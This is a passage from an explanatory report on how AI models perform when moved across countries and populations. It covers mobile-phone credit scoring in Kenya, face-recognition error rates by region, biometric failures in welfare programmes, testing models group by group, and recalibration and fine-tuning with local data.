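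Khan and Blumenstock (2016), in *Machine Learning Across Cultures*, found the same thing when they predicted who would start using mobile money, a service for sending and storing money by phone. A model from Ghana did poorly in Zambia and Pakistan. Phone habits differed, with the average user sending about 39 texts a day in Pakistan and three in Ghana. The outcome also meant something different in Pakistan, where shopkeepers often make mobile-money transactions on a customer's behalf. The phone company's records would show that customer as a user even if they had never used the service themselves.

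These results concern wealth and mobile-money use, not repayment, so they can't show how far a lender's AUC would fall. But they suggest that a lender should test an imported phone score on its own customers before relying on it.

### Local scores from phones and mobile money

A method for scoring borrowers can work in a new country even when a model trained elsewhere doesn't. Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen showed in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2020) that call records could predict who would repay a South American phone company. The riskiest fifth of customers by their score were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. The score predicted repayment better than models that used credit-bureau data, and it worked about as well for people with no bureau record. A lender in Kenya could follow the same steps with its own customers' records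 to tell Ruth from an unreliable applicant.

Kenyan lenders have used phone data to score customers since 2012, when the phone company Safaricom and a local bank launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that based its scores on customers' calls and spending on phone credit. Safaricom also runs M-Pesa, the dominant mobile-money service, and doesn't share its records freely, so other lenders ask borrowers to install an app that reads their text messages. M-Pesa sends a text after every transaction, which lets the app rebuild most of a person's financial history. Mwesigwa and colleagues describe a data scientist who spent four hours reading these records to work out what people earned, saved and bet. Lenders turn the results into hundreds of possible inputs for a credit score and usually keep fewer than 20.

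Indian app lenders have used call logs and the kinds of apps on a phone, such as shopping, banking, travel and dating apps. Lenders may need less data. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, a study of a Rwandan phone company found that records of phone-credit purchases alone predicted repayment about as well as much more intrusive data.

Kenyan lenders judge their models by the Gini coefficient, which is the AUC on a different scale:

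Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told the researchers that a good model for existing customers has a Gini of 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80), and a decent one for new applicants has a Gini of at least 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65). These are one insider's rules of thumb, but they are more believable than companies' claims at product launches. Moonshot, for example, announced that its new score was 80% better than its competitors' without naming the competitors.

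One bank manager complained that scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 still led to default rates of 15–30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues reply that the true Gini must have been much lower, because a Gini that high should mean defaults of 3–6%. But the Gini, like the AUC, measures only ranking, so a high default rate doesn't imply a low Gini. If 35% of applicants would default and the lender approves nearly all of them, the default rate will be high however good the ranking. The bank may also have measured the Gini on existing customers and then used the scorecard on new ones. The same manager said that 20–30% of first-time borrowers in the mass market default, and that lenders make their money on those who repay and borrow again.

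The Hustler Fund, the Kenyan government's 14-day loan scheme, has done far worse, with a default rate of 68.3% according to a civil rights group. A telecoms manager said that its designers left out betting and account turnover, which other lenders rely on, so that more people would qualify. But the government also promised not to report defaulters to the bureaus, and many borrowers may have seen the money as a political gift. We can't tell from the default rate which of these caused the defaults.

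### Women, rural borrowers and people the lender refused

There is very little evidence about which African borrowers these scores serve badly. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire write in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) that no public African dataset on loan defaults records enough about borrowers' sex, education and location to show this. They instead used a survey of Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict who had a bank account, and they treat having an account as a stand-in for being someone a lender would choose to serve.

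Their model adds a machine-learning correction to a simple scorecard. For each person they calculated how much of the prediction came from the scorecard, the part a lender can easily explain:

explainable share = scorecard's probability / (scorecard's probability + size of the correction)

A prediction counted as driven by machine learning if the share was below 0.7. Rural people fell into this class 18 percentage points more often than urban people. The difference was 32 points between people with primary schooling or less and those with more, and 22 points between Ugandans and Kenyans. Men and women hardly differed.

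These differences concern how easily a lender could explain a decision, not how often it would be wrong. The formula may also cause part of them. A correction of 0.05 gives an explainable share of 0.92 for someone with a scorecard probability of 0.60, but only 0.67 for someone with a probability of 0.10. Rural and less-educated people are less likely to have bank accounts, so their explainable shares would tend to fall below 0.7 even if the correction were the same size for everyone. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the share depends on the probability.

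Fraud checks pose a clearer risk to poor and rural borrowers. Moonshot looks for phones that several people have used to apply for loans. That can reveal a fraudster with four SIM cards, but families in rural areas and poor parts of cities often share a phone. Nobody has published how many honest borrowers these checks turn away.

Scores also become less accurate over time. A large Kenyan bank updates its models for existing customers every month, while Moonshot does so less often. Neither has published how fast accuracy falls. Björkegren and Grissen found that their phone score still beat the bureau models on a later group of borrowers, which is mildly reassuring, but their evidence is limited to a South American phone company in the years they studied. Kenyan lenders have another reason to update their models, because borrowers learn what raises their scores. A bank data scientist said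 that customers had noticed their credit limits rising with the number of transactions and moved money around to get higher limits.

Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight studied this behaviour in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They gave people in Kenya an app that resembled a digital lender's and paid them according to how they used their phones. People changed the habits that earned money, and some habits were much easier to change than others. When people knew the rules, a model that gave less weight to the easily changed habits made better decisions than an ordinary one. A lender can therefore favour facts that are hard to fake, even if they predict slightly less well in past data.

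All of these accuracy figures leave out the applicants whom lenders rejected, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid. The Edinburgh researchers had no outcomes for the 37–45% of applicants that the card company rejected. A lender can fill this gap by approving some applicants at random. Björkegren and colleagues worked with a Nigerian digital lender that did this for *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), which tested whether loans made people better off. Approved applicants reported greater well-being about three months later. The same design would let a lender check its score on people it normally refuses, though it would make some extra bad loans.

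### Matching a face to an identity document

Before a lender scores an applicant, it has to know who is applying. Many banks and apps ask a new customer for a selfie and compare it with the photograph on an identity card or in a government database. Software gives the pair a similarity score and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. The software makes a *false match* when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a *false non-match* when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

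The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. In a 2019 report, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to over a hundred. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for those born in Eastern Europe, and in between for South Asians. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm. The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors of both kinds.

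The training population probably explains much of this. In the 2019 tests, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, while most others had their highest rates for those faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that tracks newer algorithms, also lists too few training images of a group as a possible cause. It stresses that false matches occur even with excellent photographs, because the faces are similar. False non-matches depend heavily on picture quality and are more common when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person.

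The page's latest table, from March 2025, rates each algorithm separately. To measure false matches, NIST compares good portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth, using a threshold that produces three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then divides each algorithm's false match rates for East African and South Asian faces by its rate for Eastern European faces. A bank in Nairobi or Dhaka can look up these ratios for the product it plans to buy. The table has no ratio for West Africa, so a bank in Lagos would have to rely on the figure for whichever group did worst.

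The "overall" rate is an average over people from several regions. Suppose a vendor sets its threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 across this mixed group, and the rate for Nigerian faces is ten times as high. A bank whose customers are all Nigerian will then get 30 per 100,000, even though the brochure's figure was correct for the people in the vendor's test.

### Who pays for each kind of error

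A false match lets someone open an account or take out a loan in another person's name. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an extreme case from NIST's 2022 report. An algorithm set to wrongly match one in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 wrongly matched about one in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over. If the quotation is right, the rate for the women was about 700 times the rate for the men. The example combines the effects of age, sex and birthplace, so it greatly exaggerates the risk for a typical Nigerian customer.

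The lender loses money when the impostor disappears, but the person whose identity was stolen may lose more. If the lender reports the unpaid loan to a bureau and she has no other record, her file will show only a default, like that of the applicant whose predicted risk was 42.5%.

A false non-match prevents an honest applicant from opening an account. If 1% of applicants in one group and 3% in another fail the check, the software turns away 1,000 of every 100,000 applicants from the first group and 3,000 from the second. Branch staff who can compare the photographs by eye might correct most of these errors. A bank that operates only through an app might correct none of them, and it would never learn that these applicants were genuine.

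Some systems also compare each new face with those of all existing customers, to stop one person from opening several accounts. Here a false match hurts the honest applicant as well, because the system mistakes her for someone already enrolled. The number of comparisons makes this much more likely:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of existing customers she is compared with. With a false match rate of three per 100,000 and 10,000 customers of her sex, age group and region, the chance is 26%. If the rate is ten times as high, the chance is 95%. NIST cautions that some search algorithms don't make separate comparisons. The formula doesn't apply to those, so a buyer needs results from a search test. Either way, a bank that uses the same software for both jobs would need a much stricter threshold for the search.

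### Identity checks in use in India and Africa

NIST's tests of false non-matches compare airport photographs with good portraits. Matching a selfie taken on a cheap phone in a dim room to a worn identity card is harder, and the error rates could be much higher. No Indian or African bank appears to have published its false match and false non-match rates by region, sex or age.

Most of the available field evidence concerns fingerprints and welfare payments. India's Aadhaar system has enrolled over a billion people, and several states have required a fingerprint check for households to collect subsidised food. The Indian finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2016–17* cited failure rates of 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh, 37% in Rajasthan and 49% in Jharkhand. Differences in people's fingerprints alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range within one national system. Manual work wears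 down fingerprints, but poor connections and worn-out scanners also cause failures.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2020) describes a randomised experiment on the identity check requirement in Jharkhand, in a programme that served 15 million people. On its own, the check did not reduce theft from the programme. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10% less food on average. That loss came more from missing registrations than from matching errors, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented it.

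*Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), a report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, describes older people in Uganda who lost access to a cash grant because they had no national identity card or because their card had the wrong date of birth. Others had cards, but the scanners could not read their fingerprints. The report relies on interviews and official documents, so it shows that these failures happen but does not measure how common each one is. Face matching would help people with worn fingerprints, but not people who have no card to match against.

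## Which groups should be tested separately, and how many people does that take?

Few vendors publish results by group, so a clinic or bank that wants to know which groups its model performs poorly on will usually have to test it. It needs a list of groups, and enough people with known outcomes in each to tell a real difference in performance from chance.

### Testing a model group by group

Before seeing any results, testers should write down the groups, the measures and the size of gap that would matter. If they check 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will seem to do badly, even if the model works equally well for all of them. A surprising gap may still be worth reporting, but the testers should confirm it on new people.

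They then run the model at the threshold the clinic will use and calculate each group's sensitivity, specificity and calibration, with 95% confidence intervals. If the model finds six of the ten ill people in a group, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 88%, which is so wide that the result is almost useless.

The last step is to combine the groups. The table shows invented results for 1,000 people with a disease.

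| Ill people the model found | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 270 of 300 (90%) | 285 of 300 (95%) | 555 of 600 (93%) |
| Rural | 285 of 300 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 345 of 400 (86%) |
| Both | 555 of 600 (93%) | 345 of 400 (86%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The model misses 40% of ill rural women, four times the overall rate. Splitting the patients only by sex, or only by where they live, shows a gap of about six points, so a tester would see the problem only by splitting them by both at once.

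Chance always accounts for some of the gap between the best and worst groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from a hospital in Boston and another at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, but chance alone would produce about 0.046. None of the AUC gaps was statistically significant at either hospital.

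False alarm rates differed much more between groups. The median gap was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston, where it was significant in 107 models, and 6 per 100 at Stanford, where it was significant in 54. The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, which happens when one threshold is too high for some people and too low for others. A tester who finds this pattern should check the threshold before paying for a new model. The models may still have ranked some groups slightly worse, since the Boston test would usually have missed an AUC gap below about 0.08.

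Testers also need to count patients rather than images. One patient may have many X-rays, and treating each X-ray as a separate person made the differences in false alarms that arise by chance look about half as large as they were.

### Groups that matter in India

The two hospitals recorded patients' race in American categories, such as White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Those categories would put nearly everyone at a clinic in Mumbai or Lagos into a single group, so neither clinic could use them to compare groups of its own patients.

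Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They used the interviews and published statistics to list the divisions along which a model could be unfair in India. The table gives some of them. Dalits are the people the caste system ranks lowest, Adivasis are indigenous peoples, and "Other Backward Classes" is an official category for other disadvantaged castes.

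| Division | Share of the population | How it could affect a model |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Dalits 17%, Adivasis 8%, Other Backward Classes 40% | People who own fewer phones leave fewer records |
| Religion | Hindus 80%, Muslims 14%, others 6% | Spending, names and neighbourhoods reveal religion |
| Gender | Women 48.5% | Credit scores may rate women lower |
| Region | People from the north-east 4% | Face recognition may be less accurate |
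| Language | About 10% understand English | Many systems work only in English |

Even with the right list of groups, the records may attribute one person's data to another. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household often answer surveys on women's behalf. One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in male relatives' names, and repaid them, because they expected a credit score to be biased against women. A lender comparing men with women would count these repayments as the men's.

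Data used in place of a missing category can also mislead. An Indian postcode may contain both a slum and expensive houses, and a motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but a nuisance in Mumbai.

The interviews suggest where to look for gaps but don't measure their size. Sambasivan and colleagues also argue that making a model's results fairer can be merely cosmetic when the people it harms have little power to challenge it. Some attempts to adapt a model to a population use data that doesn't represent that population. Police in eight Indian states use a face-recognition service whose developers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

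### Groups that matter in Africa

*Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for Africa. About 80% of Africans are Black in the American sense, but most identify by nationality or ethnic group, and the continent has over 3,000 ethnic groups and 2,000 languages. A model that does well for every racial group in the United States could therefore still fail some groups in Kenya.

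The paper also proposes colonial history as a source of bias. A Nigerian clinic couldn't test for this directly, because nearly all its patients come from the same former colony, but it could test for differences that colonial rule left behind. A year later, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues interviewed experts on AI and health in Africa for *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*. One said that colonial rulers had favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 tribes, and that the western part of the country was still considered better educated. Another expected English-speaking countries to adopt AI faster than French-speaking ones.

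Sixteen of the 28 experts said that colonial history affects the use of AI in former colonies, and ten said it doesn't. The researchers also surveyed 672 members of the public in five African countries, of whom 9% saw a definite link between AI and colonialism and 36% a possible one. Everyone in that survey had finished secondary school, read English very well and knew something about AI. The survey therefore left out many of the people probably most at risk, since the experts put literacy and education among the five attributes most likely to affect a model's accuracy.

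These are opinions, and neither study measured a model's errors. For medical models, a patient's health may matter more than ethnicity or language. Some of the clearest gaps measured in Africa involve HIV, past tuberculosis, age and high blood glucose. Asiedu and colleagues add that HIV can change how the cervix looks in cancer screening images.

### American race classifiers on foreign X-rays

In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Bachina, Garin and colleagues tested whether models that infer a patient's sex, age or race from a chest X-ray work outside the United States. They trained the models on American collections and ran them on seven others, from India, China, Japan, Vietnam, Brazil and Spain. The sex models had AUCs above 0.98 on American X-rays and above 0.90 on most of the foreign ones. The age models stayed above 0.80 on most collections. The race models had AUCs above 0.82 in the United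 States, but the racial mix they predicted abroad was far from that in national censuses.

The team had to use census data because it did not know each foreign patient's race. This is weak evidence for Brazil and Spain, where a hospital's patients may differ from the general population. It is stronger for the four Asian countries, where over 99% of people count as "Asian" under the American definition, so nearly every prediction of another race is wrong.

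Prevalence shift could explain part of the failure. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of their 2023 study, reports that only 3.1% of the X-rays in the Boston collection and 10.5% of those in the Stanford one came from Asian patients. A model trained on those X-rays would label a patient Asian only on strong evidence. The AUC could not test this explanation, because calculating it requires people from at least two groups.

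Whatever the cause, a hospital in Dhaka couldn't use such a model to fill in missing records. The result also matters for developers who try to make models fairer by removing information about race. They have mostly tested their methods on American data, and the information they remove may not match any group that matters in India.

### How many people a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity of *p* to within a margin of *d*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about this many people who have the disease:

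number of ill people = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of five percentage points takes about 138 people with the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). If 2% of people have the disease, the tester has to screen about 6,900 to find them. The table assumes that the disease is equally common in every group.

| Estimate of a 90% sensitivity | Ill people | People to screen at 2% prevalence |
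|---|---|---|
| Whole population, within 10 points | 35 | 1,700 |
| Whole population, within 5 points | 138 | 6,900 |
| A group that is 18% of the population, within 5 points | 138 | 38,000 |
| A group that is 4% of the population, within 5 points | 138 | 173,000 |

Testers can avoid screening the rest of the population if they can find members of the group directly. But everyone they include needs the reference test, even people the model marks as healthy, or the testers won't know how many cases it missed. Specificity is much easier to measure, because estimating a specificity of 70% to within five points takes about 323 healthy people, and any of these surveys would have far more.

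Comparing two groups takes more people than measuring one. With 138 ill people in each group and a sensitivity near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so a study could easily miss a real gap of five.

Checking calibration also takes many people. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30% across the tests. One rule of thumb calls for at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. At 2% prevalence, a sample of the whole population would need about 56,000 people to include 200 with the outcome from a group that makes up 18% of the population.

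Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for the particular model and population, because a rule of thumb can give a number that is too small or larger than necessary. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) extends this approach to account for uncertainty about how well the model will perform and to allow a separate precision target for minority groups.

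Lenders have an easier task because default is much more common than most diseases. If 20% of first-time borrowers default and a group makes up 18% of a lender's customers, the lender would need about 3,800 loans to find 138 defaulters from that group. It would already have the repayment records, but it might not know which borrowers belonged to the group.

### Cheaper samples and what they cost

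A hospital could instead run a case-control test, like the South African comparison of tuberculosis software. It would select 138 patients known to be ill and 323 known to be healthy from the group it wants to test, which is 461 people instead of 38,000. However, its records include only the cases doctors found, and if those were the more obvious ones, the model's sensitivity will look too high.

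Case-control sampling also distorts measurements of calibration. Suppose a model gives everyone exactly the right risk, and testers draw equal numbers of ill and healthy people from each of two groups, with prevalences of 2% and 10%. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 84% of those sampled from the first group will be ill, compared with 50% from the second. The model will seem to underestimate risk in both groups, and much more in the first. Testers who know the two prevalences can correct this by counting each healthy person 49 times in the first group and nine times in the second.

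*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem in models trained on selected data. If selection depends only on the outcome, even an otherwise ideal model will be miscalibrated in the full population, but in the same way for every group. If selection also depends on the group, the miscalibration can differ between groups.

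Another way to save money is to pool patients from several hospitals. For example, ten hospitals could contribute 14 ill people each. But when Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant AUC gap between racial groups, although none had one within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals. The larger sample probably doesn't explain the result, even though larger samples can detect smaller gaps, because no gap was significant when the team averaged the within-hospital differences.

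Comparing groups within each hospital avoids the problem, but each hospital then needs enough people from every group. If testers also separate patients by age and type of X-ray, the groups quickly become too small to compare.

### Groups that nobody can safely record

Some categories are too dangerous to record in a patient's file. Asiedu and colleagues count 32 African countries that criminalise homosexuality, three of which can punish it with death. Rwanda removed ethnicity from its identity cards after the 1994 genocide, in which killers used the cards to pick out Tutsi. In other places the data don't exist or aren't public. India has no official figures on its gay and transgender population, and Sambasivan and colleagues cite a report of little political will to publish data by caste or religion.

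A tester could guess a person's group from their surname, but wrong guesses make the gap in a model's sensitivity between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups have the same number of ill people, and the model detects 90% of them in one group and 70% in the other. If surnames identify the right group 80% of the time, the tester will measure 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Asking volunteers to state their group to an independent researcher, who gives the hospital only totals, would produce more accurate labels. But the people most afraid of being identified would probably not volunteer.

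### Equal error rates or equal calibration

Two groups in one clinic can differ in prevalence just as two clinics can. If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% in both groups, the share of positive results that are correct (the positive predictive value) is 25% in a group where 10% of people are ill and 5.8% in one where 2% are. To reach 25% in the second group while keeping its sensitivity at 90%, the model would need a specificity of 94.5%. Raising the threshold for that group would increase specificity, but the model would miss more of the group's ill members.

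The same conflict applies to risk scores. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model can't be well calibrated in every group and also have the same spread of scores across groups for both ill people and healthy people. Yang and colleagues found this conflict in models that identify X-rays with no disease, where models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

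Pfohl and colleagues conclude that unequal results don't prove a model is faulty, because even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups that differ. Their analysis offers some help in choosing a measure, and the same reasoning applies to a model that moves between clinics. If the groups differ only in prevalence, testers should compare sensitivity and specificity. A gap suggests a problem with the images, the labels or the assumption that the disease looks the same in both groups. If people with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups, testers should compare calibration instead.

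### Fairness in one hospital may not carry over to another

Even a model that passes these tests in one hospital may fail them in another, as Yang and colleagues found with their models from Boston. For fluid around the lungs, fairness between age groups carried over almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 between the original hospital and new ones. But for collapsed lungs, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race together was −0.50.

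Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model when only the original hospital's data are available. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and patient group, models that stored the least information about patients' race, sex or age had smaller average gaps between groups at new sites than models chosen for being the fairest in Boston. This seemed to support removing such information.

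In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that removing all information about group membership from a model can create new bias. A model with no information about patients' sex has to flag the same share of men and women. If 20% of men and 5% of women have the disease, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 15 percentage points. In one test on Taiwanese credit data, removing group information lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.68 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.08 to 0.14.

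Removing only some of the demographic information from a model may still help. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that a simple removal method reduced the underdiagnosis of some age groups by chest X-ray models, although more complex traces of the information remained. This is consistent with Parikh and colleagues' explanation that earlier methods succeeded because most of them never removed all the information. None of these experiments included African patients, so a hospital in Kampala that bought a model adjusted in this way would have to test it again on its own patient groups.

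## How much of the gap can local data repair?

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients can use the results to repair it. The hospital can move the threshold, recalibrate the scores, fine-tune the model or train a new one. Each option generally takes more local data than the one before, though the amounts vary widely by task.

### Moving the threshold

A new threshold changes which scores count as positive but not the scores themselves. It works well when every score has shifted up or down, as after a software update. A programme with no laboratory results can choose a threshold that refers as many people as its staff used to, as the team in Manila did. To aim for a particular sensitivity, a programme needs at least a few dozen patients with confirmed disease.

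*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) tested three ways of moving a COVID-19 model between four British hospital groups: leaving it unchanged, setting a new threshold, and fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning gave the best results, but all three versions were good enough to be useful.

Adjusting a model's threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing another. In Tanzania, an adjustment that caught more cases of tuberculosis also produced many more false alarms.

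### Correcting for a different prevalence

A clinic where the disease is rarer can correct the predicted risks without any local test results, as long as it knows the local prevalence. The method uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes's theorem:

odds of disease given *x* = [p(*x* | ill) / p(*x* | healthy)] × prevalence odds

If p(*x* | *y*) is the same in both places, so that ill people look the same to the model and healthy people do too, only the prevalence odds change. This gives:

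new odds = old odds × (local prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

Suppose a model trained on a population where 10% of people are ill gives a 30% risk to a patient at a clinic where 2% are ill. The patient's uncorrected odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. The prevalence odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 at the clinic and 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 in training. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.0204 / 0.111 = 0.079, or a risk of 7.3%. To treat people whose true risk is at least 30%, the clinic would need a cutoff of 70% on the uncorrected score.

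Godau and colleagues built this correction into a fuller recalibration method and tested it on their 30 imaging tasks. The method kept calibration error close to zero, reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, and still worked when the estimate of local prevalence was slightly off. However, the tests resampled the same images, so they could not change p(*x* | *y*), which often changes when a model moves to a real clinic.

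A clinic that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from the share of people the model flags:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% flagged 312 of 1,000 people in the clinic where the disease was rarer. The formula correctly gives a prevalence of (0.312 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 2%. If a different camera had lowered specificity to 65%, the model would have flagged 361 people, the formula would have given 10%, and the clinic would have wrongly concluded that its risks needed no correction.

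Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a related method on five collections of short texts, including financial news. The method estimates the new frequencies from a model's own predictions. It reduced calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two collections with the largest initial error, and had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the error much further.

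### Recalibrating with local outcomes

A clinic that knows which of its patients turned out to be ill can fit the correction to those outcomes. A common method, Platt scaling, estimates two numbers, *a* and *b*:

log of new odds = *a* + *b* × log of old odds

Changing *a* raises or lowers every risk, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or brings them closer together. The prevalence correction above uses *b* = 1 and *a* = −1.69.

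None of this can improve the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. The prevalence correction, for example, turns a risk of 30% into 7.3% and a risk of 50% into 15.5%, which keeps them in the same order. Perfectly recalibrating a model with an AUC of 0.5 would require giving every patient the same risk, the local prevalence. Separate corrections for men and women could change the overall AUC by changing how men rank relative to women, but the AUC within each group would stay the same.

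Recalibration can take more data than a small hospital has. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) examined a model used at three Tennessee hospitals to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. Under statistical guidelines, the large urban hospital needed 14,224 patients and had 42,303. The two smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 but had only 3,187 and 905. Recalibrating the model on the smaller hospitals' own patients improved calibration on average but made it less stable. Pooling the records of all three hospitals didn't help, because at least 88% of them came from the urban hospital. Copying existing records to reach the required number helped the hospital with 3,187 patients but not the one with 905, where the correction probably fitted the quirks of a few patients.

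In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue against recalibrating a model before anyone knows why its predicted risks are wrong. They imagine a cancer model from hospital A that gives the wrong risks at hospital B because B's pathologists grade tumours differently. Recalibration would correct the risks, but if B is about to adopt A's way of grading, the original model will soon be the better one. A lender could make the same mistake by recalibrating on data from a month when a mobile-money network failed and many reliable customers paid late. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding the cause takes expertise and good data, which a district hospital may lack. Such a hospital could still recalibrate, but it should check the risks again whenever its equipment, rules or patients change.

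### An Indian eye model in France

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a performance loss recalibration can repair. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, they trained a model on 2,930 retinal photographs from APTOS, an Indian collection, to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Patients at grade 2 or above need a specialist. They tested the model on 366 other APTOS photographs and on 1,744 from Messidor-2, a French collection.

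They measured agreement with human graders by *quadratic weighted kappa*:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so grading a grade 4 eye as 0 counts 16 times as much as grading it as 3. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Indian photographs | French photographs | French, with new cut-offs |
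|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 35.0% | 67.6% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 96.6% | 77.7% |
| Kappa | 0.873 | 0.455 | 0.583 |

For the last column, the researchers chose the thresholds on some of the French photographs and tested them on the rest. This recovered about a third of the lost agreement. The model originally found 160 of the 457 French photographs that warranted referral to a specialist. With the new threshold it would find about 309, but false alarms would rise from 44 to about 287. The remaining loss comes from the fall in AUC, which changing the threshold cannot reverse.

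The model moved from India to Europe, so this problem is not limited to Western models. The cause of the lower AUC is unclear because the cameras, the patients and possibly the grading rules all differed. The French collection also had a smaller share of eyes at the most severe grade (2% compared with 9%), and those eyes are probably the easiest to tell from healthy ones.

Some of the gap depended on technical choices unrelated to the patients. When the team left out a contrast-enhancing step for the French photographs, kappa fell from 0.455 to 0.326. When they trained the model four times from different random starting points, kappa hardly changed on the Indian photographs but ranged from 0.327 to 0.455 on the French ones. The table shows the best of the four. Boumeshed and colleagues cite a more elaborate model by another team that reached 0.642 on the same French photographs, with cut-offs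 chosen only on Indian ones. This model recovered more of the gap than local recalibration did. The commercial eye-screening systems that kept their accuracy in Thailand and Zambia are also much larger efforts than this one.

### British COVID-19 models in Vietnam

To improve the ranking, a hospital has to change the model itself. Fine-tuning does this by continuing to train the finished model on data from local patients whose outcomes are known. This adjusts the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine how it combines its inputs, which can change how it ranks patients.

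Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained a model to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and routine blood tests. They used data from about 115,000 visits to hospitals in Oxford, then tested the model in Britain and at two infectious disease hospitals in Vietnam. They had to leave out several of the usual blood measurements, such as C-reactive protein, because the Vietnamese database did not contain them. Even so, AUCs at the British hospitals were between 0.76 and 0.82.

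The unchanged model was close to useless in Vietnam. At the threshold chosen in Oxford, it flagged 91% of the COVID-19 patients in Ho Chi Minh City but also 86% of the other patients, so measuring only sensitivity would have made the transfer look successful.

The team then trained on the earliest 20% of patients at each Vietnamese hospital (between 320 and 370 people) and used the next 20% to choose a threshold. They also trained models from scratch on the same patients. The table gives the AUCs.

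| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| British model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| New model, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| British model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| New model, trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

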